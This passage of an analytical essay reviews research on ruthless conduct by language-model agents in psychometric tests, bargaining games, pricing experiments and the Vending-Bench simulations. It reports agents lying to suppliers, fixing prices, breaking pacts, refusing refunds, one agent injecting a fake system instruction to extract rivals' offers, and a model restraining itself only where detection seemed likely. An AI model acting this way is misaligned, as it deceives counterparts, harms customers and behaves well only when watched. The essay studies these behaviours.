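In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3. The models typically scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the other two traits when told that their answers were private. Most scored lower when the prompt said they were applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most scored higher when the job was to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees, although the prompt didn't tell them how to answer.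 When it told them to project a "ruthless strategic profile", most models' Machiavellianism scores rose by more than 70 points out of 100.

That last result shows only that models will answer as a ruthless person would when asked to. The restructuring job is more relevant to business agents, because there the model got only a hint of what the employer wanted. A model that condemns Dana's lie in a neutral conversation might judge it less harshly after being told that it works for a company fighting to survive. Researchers should therefore test the matched stories both in a neutral conversation and with that company background.

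### Before and after post-training

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, says that early models' raised Dark Triad scores directly reflected uncurated pretraining text. The TRAIT results seem to fit this claim, since four base models averaged 27.0 on the Dark Triad, compared with 9.3 for five post-trained models.

Those were mostly different models, but the same paper makes a cleaner comparison by following one base model, Llama 2 7B, through post-training. Training on example conversations cut its Machiavellianism score by 35.4 points, and training on preferred answers then changed it by only 0.6. Across the three dark traits, training on examples cut the score by an average of about 41 points, or 81.1%, so the base model must have started near 50. A model that answers at random would also score 50, since half the options are high in the trait. Llama 2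 may therefore have been guessing rather than expressing anything it had learned from ruthless people.

By contrast, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose unethical means to a goal more often than davinci-002, a base model. But davinci-002 is a weaker model and may be worse at seeing which means would work, so this isn't strong evidence that post-training made the models less ethical.

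Post-training can also create a leaning that the base model didn't show. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small base models with their post-trained versions on disputes between two countries. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably. A real preference should reverse the answer, so they used only disputes where it generally did. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from leaning slightly against China before post-training to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

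Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have preferences their questions don't reveal. Mistral 7B, one of the base models, gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its apparent neutrality means little. Qwen's results are better evidence because both versions answered in the required format.

A more natural test for a base model is to let it continue a text. After each story about Dana, the tester could take the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "I admire her" to that of "I despise her" and put the four results into the same formula. The same test can be used on the post-trained version. The text before the story should vary too, since a business columnist and a hospital patient may judge Dana differently.

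An assistant's verdict on Dana is therefore poor evidence about its pretraining text, because post-training may have taught it to excuse her lie, or to condemn her even though the base model had learned to approve.

### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with their decisions in detailed situations. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps of this kind in six models, which varied in size by value, culture and topic. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between how models describe their personality and how they behave.

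A model's choices can be more lenient than its judgements. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models held patients responsible for harmful habits about as much as people did, but were less inclined than people to hold them responsible for losing access to treatment. On that second question, models that reason before answering stayed close to the human ratings. In business, the opposite gap is more worrying, such as when an agent calls price-fixing illegal and then fixes prices.

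*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the way a tester asks also affects the apparent size of the gap. Using the same case for both halves of the comparison helps. After a model has rated Dana's lie, the tester can open a new conversation, give the model Dana's job and ask it to write to the hospital. Repeating this over many stories would show how often models tell a lie they have condemned, and whether the models that give ruthless winners the most extra credit also lie the most. If the ratings don't predict the letters, a developer could train a model to disapprove of Dana without making it any more honest in her job.

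## Conduct in bargaining, pricing and repeated games

Researchers often study conduct with simple games because every choice has a known payoff, which makes the conduct easier to interpret. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points that Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, with the row player's points first.

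| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 10 points instead of 6 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate, because each can respond to what the other has done. An "always defect" player ignores past moves, while a "tit for tat" player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each and two constant defectors earn 20 each. A constant defector beats a tit-for-tat player by 28 to 18, but 28 is less than half of what each player earns when both play tit for tat.

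Defecting is selfish, but it isn't necessarily ruthless, since the players in this game make no promises and tell no lies. Textbooks also recommend it when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both should defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. A model may defect throughout because it has learned this argument.

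### Naming a strategy from ten moves

Huynh and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify which of four fixed strategies produced a series of moves. Its training data came from simple programs that played these strategies with occasional random errors, and it identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then used it to classify games played by language models, keeping only classifications with confidence above 90%.

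Ten moves often fit more than one strategy. If both players cooperate throughout, each could be following tit for tat, "always cooperate" or "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Huynh and colleagues therefore added rules that credit a game to every strategy that fits it. A scripted opponent that defects once and then cooperates again would distinguish the three. An "always cooperate" player would keep cooperating, a tit-for-tat player would defect once in return, and a win-stay, lose-shift player would start defecting and continue, because defecting against a cooperating opponent gives a good result.

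By this count, few of the models were mainly defectors. "Always defect" made up 10.2% of the strategies identified for GPT-4o and 19.7% for Mistral Large. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common strategy was "always cooperate", at 31.7%.

### English text as an explanation

In an appendix to the same study, Huynh and colleagues report that models were most likely to defect constantly when prompted in English and to cooperate unconditionally when prompted in Vietnamese. They suggest that English training text is full of game theory and stories of individuals maximising their own gains, while Vietnamese brings out community-minded norms. If they are right, this would be some of the most direct evidence that pretraining text shapes competitive conduct.

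However, the study's main text reports nearly the opposite, with constant defection most common under Arabic prompts and second most common under Vietnamese, while models prompted in English favour win-stay, lose-shift. Models also appear more cooperative in English in the study's other game, in which three players each decide whether to contribute 10 to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. Models given a cooperative persona contributed more often in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points.

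A mix-up over labels may explain some of the conflicting results. The paper calls option A defection, but its payoff table makes A the cooperative choice unless the numbers are penalties, as the results section calls them. If some of the analysis treated the numbers as rewards and some as penalties, constant defectors would have been counted as constant cooperators. The mix-up can't explain the conflict over tit for tat, because a player who copies the other's moves is still copying when the labels are swapped. According to the appendix, Chinese prompts favour tit for tat, but according to the main text they rarely produce it.

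Even a consistent language effect would not show that individualist text caused it. A model may be worse at interpreting the game in one language. Huynh and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku misread the smallest payoffs in Vietnamese and maximised its penalties by mistake. Small features of the prompt that have nothing to do with culture also affect behaviour. The agent listed first defected more than the agent listed second, and translation changes a prompt far more than swapping two names does. Game theory and tales of self-made individuals are also very different kinds of text, and only the tales are likely to teach admiration.

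In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 bargaining games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati between pairs drawn from four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 units, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing.

| Language | First offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
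| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

These results do not fit a general theory that English makes models more selfish. Models made clearly lower offers in Punjabi than in the other languages, and they accepted offers significantly more often in English than in Gujarati or Punjabi. But in a game where both sides could gain by exchanging resources, models traded least in English (16.1 units on average, compared with about 18.7 in the other languages). When they haggled over the price of one item, language made no significant difference to who got the better deal.

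The design also leaves open whether language was the cause. The models in the Indian-language games were told "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly", but those in the English games got no such instruction. The word "accordingly" might prompt a model to act like a stereotypical Punjabi trader. The main pattern held when the instruction was reworded or written in the target language, but every version still identified the model as a speaker of that language. Two more conditions would help separate the effect of language from that of identity. These are English games in which the model is told that it is a Punjabi speaker, and Punjabi games in which the other player simply opens in Punjabi.

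Comparisons with people don't suggest that models are unusually selfish either. In *Nicer than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents who defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and readily forgave opponents who defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated less and behaved more like people. All three models are now old. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with people in bargaining. The models made opening offers at the extremes and adapted to the situation less than people did. They also occasionally used deceptive tactics, the only one of these habits that counts as ruthless.

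### Warm and dominant negotiators

If ruthless models got better deals when negotiating with other models, developers who train agents for profit would have a problem whatever the pretraining text contained. The largest test so far is a round-robin competition between AI negotiators, with prompts written by people from dozens of countries. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed about 120,000 negotiations in the first version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) and more than 180,000 in the version published in 2026. They had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

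Warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more points in the deals they did reach, but at the cost of creating less value for both sides together, and dominance did not make a deal more likely. A cold bargainer who gets 70% of the gains in half of its negotiations averages 35%, while a warm one who gets half of the gains in 80% of them averages 40%. (These figures are invented.)

One agent, named "The Art of the Deal", closely fits the idea of a ruthless winner. It was prompted to use "ruthless tactics" and told that "fairness or perception does not matter". MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents often walked away from it and that it struggled to gain much for itself.

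But warmth does not guarantee honesty, and other results from the competition are less reassuring. The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" told the agent to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal, and the agent did well. The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one, and falsely assured them that it would not see their answers. The deception worked, although counterparts rated their dealings with this agent among the worst in the competition. The study gives better evidence that hostility hurts a negotiator than that deceit does.

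Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a more controlled follow-up that would vary warmth and dominance separately in small steps and test every pairing of agents. They ask whether Machiavellianism is high dominance and low warmth or something more. "Therapist 2.0" suggests it is something more, since a manipulator can be very warm. They also caution that the traits an agent displays need not reflect stable dispositions. Human entrants supplied the competition's prompts, so the results mostly show which instructions work.

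### What a persona does to a deal

Assigned personas can change prices a great deal. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 rounds of bargaining over an item that cost the seller 40 to make and for which the buyer would pay at most 60. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller, and a price below 50 counted as a win for the buyer.

| Persona | Wins as seller | Average price as seller | Wins as buyer | Average price as buyer |
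|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| None | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |

The cunning persona allowed misleading claims, but it did no better than the competitive one. Either deception gave no advantage over being openly tough, or the cunning agents deceived less than their instructions allowed. The results don't distinguish between these explanations because they record prices but not how often the agents lied.

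Some statements were certainly lies. In one printed exchange, a seller with a "desperate" persona begged for 50, said this was its rock-bottom price and claimed it would default on its loans if it went lower. Its cost was 40, so the bottom line was false, though that kind of puffing is conventional in bargaining. The loans were an invented fact, since the printed instructions don't mention any.

These experiments show that models can play a cunning trader, not that they do so by default. The runs with no persona are better evidence of default behavior. In those runs, the models got slightly less than half of the available gains in both roles, and won less often than selfish agents but more often than cooperative ones. They may have looked soft partly because most of the personas they faced pushed hard for a better price.

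These results seem to conflict with those of the competition, where ruthless instructions backfired. The two are hard to compare directly because Jeon and colleagues counted both failed talks and prices of exactly 50 as draws. How hard an agent pushes also matters. A competitive seller who asks for 56 still leaves the buyer a gain of 4, but one who cares only about winning may demand so much that the buyer has no reason to accept.

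### Two sellers who cannot talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave models a more realistic job, which was to set prices for two competing firms. Each item costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

items and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

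This market contains a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms charge 1.92, each earns about 34 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.70, it earns about 41 and the other's earnings fall to 22. If both cut to 1.70, they earn about 30 each. Cooperating here means keeping prices high, so customers, who are not players in the game, pay more.

Each firm's agent set a price in each of 300 periods. It saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It did not know the demand formula or that its competitor was also a language model, and the two agents could not send messages. Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that agents should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

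With GPT-4, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. The average under the undercutting prompt was about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices were higher under the profitability prompt, and some exceeded the monopoly price. Agents with either prompt agreed in all 20 trials that a lower price usually sells more, so the reminder about undercutting did not work by giving them new information.

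Newer models behave similarly. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79. They also ran auctions in which two GPT-4 bidders valued an item equally and could not chat with each other. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value with a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% with a reminder that higher bids win more often.

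To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. They found only 239 in more than 88,000 sentences. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profitability prompt.

They then tested whether such worries affect prices. They rewound the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", erased its other notes and let it set a price. Across 3,024 trials, sentences like this one raised prices by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The worry therefore affects prices, but it can explain only part of the gap between 1.47 and the prices the agents reached.

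The agents also punished price cuts, though mildly. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the profitability prompt cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and agents with the undercutting prompt by about 0.2 cents. An agent playing strict tit for tat would have matched the whole cut.

Fish and colleagues say that nobody knows what in training makes models avoid price wars. Ordinary business advice is a plausible source. They cite a survey in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred undercutting. A model could therefore learn to set high prices from competent managers, even if it was never trained on text that praises tycoons.

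### Fixing prices by chat

The high prices in that experiment arose without an agreement, but agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices openly, as a forum post called *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* shows. In each of its simulated auctions, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The sale price was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, so higher asking prices meant higher sale prices. The agents had instructions to maximise profit and an optional chat channel.

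Agents from every major developer used it to fix prices in at least some games. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the other sellers, "We must stay firm and not undercut." Grok 4 proposed taking turns to get the best buyer. Another model, o3, rated each log from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%.

There is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. The prompt told each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that risk checks happened elsewhere, which may have suggested that legal compliance was someone else's job. The judge also applied a broad standard. In a game where sellers couldn't message one another, the judge gave Claude Opus 4 a 9 for arranging with a buyer to trade at 52, which sidesteps the auction but is not price-fixing between competitors. Still, when agents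 messaged other sellers asking them to hold a minimum price, it is hard to read that as anything but price-fixing. The experiment did not test whether an explicit instruction to obey antitrust law would stop these messages.

A model that can identify collusion as illegal may still set collusive prices. Fish and colleagues show an October 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4, told a user that it would not help sellers collude and that collusion was illegal and unethical. GPT-4 also set the prices in most of their high-priced markets.

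### Soft on rivals or hard on buyers

Too much cooperation can produce a cartel as easily as too little. A model that trusts its partners, forgives them and avoids conflict will do well in a prisoner's dilemma, but the same habits keep prices high when its partner is another seller. Some pricing results fit this account. When agents with the two prompts competed against each other, those with the profitability prompt charged more and earned less. A ruthless agent would have undercut its competitor rather than lose customers to it.

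The chat messages are harder to excuse. In one game, o3 told other sellers how much a buyer was bidding and suggested asking prices that would raise the sale price. Collusion like this disregards the people it harms, even if the sellers are considerate to one another. But the tycoon in the theory is much more like a seller who would cheat anybody than one who cares only about other sellers.

Giving agents a chance to profit by breaking the pact would help to distinguish overly cooperative agents from ruthless ones. In the last round of an auction, a seller that has promised to ask for 70 could ask for 65 and take the sale, and the others could not punish it later. An overly cooperative agent would probably keep its promise, while a ruthless one would break it, as agents on Vending-Bench have done. The researcher could also change the buyers, for example by telling the sellers that they are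 selling to clinics short of money. If the sellers fix prices just as often, concern for the buyers plays little part in their decisions. If the sellers stop, the original cartels may have formed because nothing in the task drew the model's attention to the buyers.

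## Conduct in business simulations and contests between agents

The agents in the pricing experiments did little except set prices. An agent that runs a business also haggles with suppliers, answers complaints and deals with competitors, so it has many more ways to behave badly. Much of the public evidence on how such agents behave comes from Vending-Bench 2, whose leaderboard lists 63 models.

### How Vending-Bench works

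In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email and moves the deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

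Andon Labs designed the simulated year to be difficult. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. Every refund lowers the score, which is the final bank balance.

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a fan site's summary of an Andon Labs report, quotes an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance and describes this as the whole prompt. The prompt Andon Labs prints is longer. It names the agent Charles Paxton and gives it an employer and practical details such as a storage address. An agent could read "whatever it takes" as permission to lie, though the phrase doesn't order it to.

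Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' vending machines at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. In the July 2026 games, the agents used human pseudonyms, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the games. They knew that their competitors were AI models but not which ones. They could also write to "management", which always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

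Scores from the solo and Arena versions aren't comparable, because competitors in the Arena drive prices down and take customers. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone, and the Japanese site TechFeed puts its Arena balance at about $7,000. TechRepublic mistakenly reported the $11,182 as an Arena result and said Opus 5 earned it partly by breaking agreements with rival agents. The solo version has no rival agents, so broken agreements can't explain any of that figure.

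### The $2.15 price floor

Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes an episode from the July games. Three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

According to Сизов, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to management because undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification.

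One cent can matter this much because Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Suppose customers buy a hypothetical 60 bottles a day. Three sellers charging $2.15 would sell 20 each and make a daily profit of $13.00 each. If one broke the pact and charged $2.14, it would sell all 60 and make $38.40. Once the other two matched that price, each seller would make $12.80 and again have a reason to go a cent lower.

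An agent can work out the advantage of cutting its price without having read praise of anyone. That advantage explains Sol's price cut but doesn't excuse the promise Sol made before it. Sol needed the other agents to believe in the price floor, because otherwise they might have gone to $2.14 first. Sol also wanted management to punish Opus 5 for charging a price that Sol itself had introduced.

### Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

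Andon Labs' reports on Anthropic's models cover February to September 2026, and they don't show a steady trend.

Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February, had a then-record solo average of $8,018, about 46% above the previous best. According to Claude World, it promised a customer $3.50 for an expired Snickers bar and then decided not to send the money. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier after claiming to be a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had ordered from others too. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

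Some of the conduct on the list is not ruthless in the sense used here. When a competitor ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it supplies at markups of 22% to 75%. This was a hard bargain, but the buyer knew the price and could refuse. Keeping the names of good suppliers secret is also fair. The agent also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, and whether that was deceitful depends on what it told them about the prices.

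Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview is hard to compare because its Arena instructions were harsh. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model, describes a prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

In May, Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8. It still fixed prices, but less often than they had. In one game it agreed to fix prices and raised its core drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't return to the agreed prices.

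When Opus 4.8 turned down a bad option, its reasoning was usually about risk. It declined one price pact as "risky and probably against the rules". In another case it noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices by message, and went ahead. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rejected collusion on the grounds that integrity matters more than short-term gains. Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 was avoiding bad consequences rather than acting on principle.

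This reading fits the quoted reasoning, but the quotations are a selection, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its choices. An experiment could test the reading more directly. If fear of punishment keeps Opus 4.8 honest, it should collude more when Andon Labs removes the reporting tool and less when management starts imposing fines. A principled agent would behave the same way in both versions. The difference matters to a company buying the model because many activities in a real business go unmonitored.

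Claude Fable 5, tested in June, behaved even worse. It lied to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote. Across five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only agent to propose a price cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Because Fable 5 played in all five games, it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 would have proposed a cartel if Fable 5 hadn't been there to do it first.

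Fable 5 also contradicted itself within a single game. Andon Labs quotes it ruling out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later planning a pricing agreement that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than on how much harm it does. Another possible explanation is that training data contains many more explicit refusals of insurance fraud than of quiet price agreements.

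In July, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke eleven truces, but that number is harder to interpret without knowing how many it made. Days earlier, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two results could both be right, because a model faces different situations in Anthropic's general tests than in a year of running a business. A buyer who wants an agent to run a business shouldn't rely on the general tests.

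Opus 5.5, tested in September, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. In one email, it listed prices it said a previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs found that each was 78 to 80 percent of the real price, so a can of Coke that cost about $1.20 was listed at $0.95. Opus 5.5 also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

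The change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 therefore affected cartels much more than lies. A general taste for ruthless winning, learned from stories about tycoons, should affect both. Such a taste also doesn't easily explain the alternation between releases. Outsiders can't rule out that the pretraining text changed each time, but the amount of praise for tycoons in so many web pages and books is unlikely to have fallen, risen and fallen again within eight months. Post-training is the more likely source of the swings, since developers can revise it for every release. Pretraining text could still have supplied the tactics, or a leaning that some versions of post-training suppress better than others.

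### How much twelve runs can show

Five games are too few to say much about Fable 5, so Andon Labs ran more tests in internal business simulations separate from the Arena. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

Fisher's exact test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap like this. There were 13 runs with cartels out of 24. If the choice of model made no difference, those 13 could have fallen anywhere among the 24, and there are 2,496,144 ways to pick 13 runs from 24. The number of ways in which exactly k of them belong to Fable 5 is

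C(12, k) × C(12, 13 − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The splits at least as lopsided as the real one are those with k of 9 or more.

| Fable 5 runs with cartels | Opus 4.8 runs with cartels | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 108,900 | 4.36% |
| 10 | 3 | 14,520 | 0.58% |
| 11 | 2 | 792 | 0.03% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | under 0.01% |
| Total | | 124,224 | 4.98% |

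A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided splits in the other direction, since nobody knew beforehand that Fable 5 would be worse. These have the same total probability, so p is about 0.10, meaning that two identical models would show a gap this large about one time in ten. The result is suggestive, and more runs could make it convincing. The same rates over 24 runs for each model would give a p of about 0.008.

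Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of coordination was still more than twice as high after allowing for the number of emails, so email volume explains only part of the gap.

By contrast, the evidence for a change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is statistically stronger, even though it comes from fewer games. Opus 5 took part in or proposed cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. There are 210 ways to place six cartel games among ten, and only one of them puts all six with Opus 5, so p is 1/210, or about 0.005. The design is weak, however, because the two models faced different opponents. Opus 5 played against Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed the $2.15 floor. Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded.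 To separate the model's effect from that of its opponents, Andon Labs would have to test both models against the same opponents.

Both calculations may also overstate the evidence, because Andon Labs compares many models on many kinds of conduct and naturally writes about the most striking contrasts. In ten comparisons of identical models, chance alone would produce about one with a p of 0.10 or lower.

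### GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7

OpenAI's models had a better record than Anthropic's for much of 2026. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who asked, whereas Opus 4.7 refunded none. GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels in those games but refused to join any in the later games with Fable 5.

Andon Labs calls GPT-6 Sol the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers. The model also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It won three of its four Arena games and averaged $10,530 there, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

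Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, misbehaved in more ways than either. It lied to both competitors and suppliers, refused most refunds, and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In one case, it asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could match $2.45, then two steps later falsely told another supplier that its wholesaler was "at" $2.45. Opus 5.5 had done the same thing with its $1.00 soda quote.

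None of the three models colluded in these games. A different company trained each one, presumably on different text, but all three invented prices when they negotiated. They may have learned this from the web, where the tactic is common and advice on haggling often includes the line "I've had a better offer elsewhere". The task could equally explain it, because it rewards low purchase prices and gives suppliers no way to check a claim.

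### Whether ruthlessness pays

GPT-6 Astra was the most profitable model in Andon Labs' September comparison, with a solo average of $15,515. Andon Labs reports that it never lied. The result shows that a model can finish first without cheating its suppliers.

| Model | Average solo balance | Lies to suppliers reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
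| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The two honest models average about $11,500 and the six others about $10,700, but this gap is not evidence that honesty improves results. With only two models in one group, a single weak one can reverse the order. Opus 4.8, which was honest but did much worse than earlier Opus models, would lower the honest average. The models also differ in general ability, which probably matters more than their ethics. A simulated year costs $810 to run with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so Astra's lead over its lying relative may come from being larger and more careful.

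Astra's $15,515 comes from the solo test, which has no competitors to betray or conspire with. The result shows that a model can make a lot of money without deceiving suppliers, but not how Astra would respond if a competitor proposed a price floor.

Looking at one kind of misconduct at a time is more informative than comparing whole models. Refusing refunds, for example, barely affects the final balance. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. That is about $109 a game for Sol, or 1.5% of its final balance of roughly $7,400. If Opus 5 had paid as much, it would have finished each game about $108 poorer. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Ignoring them did save money, but only a trivial amount, and a real business that treated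 customers this way would lose some of them.

Lying to suppliers could be worth much more, because the purchase price affects every sale. Opus 5.5 used a false quote to get sodas for $1.00 instead of $1.35. If it sold 20 cans a day, an invented figure, the 35-cent difference would save about $2,550 over a year. But the saving is a return on lying only if an honest buyer would have paid more. The new supplier might have agreed to $1.10, or even $1.00, if Opus 5.5 had just asked. Andon Labs says that the most successful models get good prices through persistent negotiation or by finding better suppliers, and both can be done honestly.

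The best evidence that honesty costs an agent money comes from Opus 4.8, which stopped deceiving suppliers but accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Giving up false quotes may explain some of that difference. But Andon Labs also describes blunders by Opus 4.8 that had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price after sales had stopped. It did much better with less reasoning, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory, but it still trailed Opus 4.7. Because of these other problems, its results can't show how much honesty costs.

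Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, did poorly for similar reasons. It finished twelfth in the solo test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggled weakly. It also suspected throughout that it was being tested, which may have made it overcautious.

Cartels haven't reliably brought success either. Fable 5 was the only agent to propose them in its Arena games, and it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 colluded in every game and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol. The effort an agent puts into organising a cartel may benefit a competitor that undercuts it.

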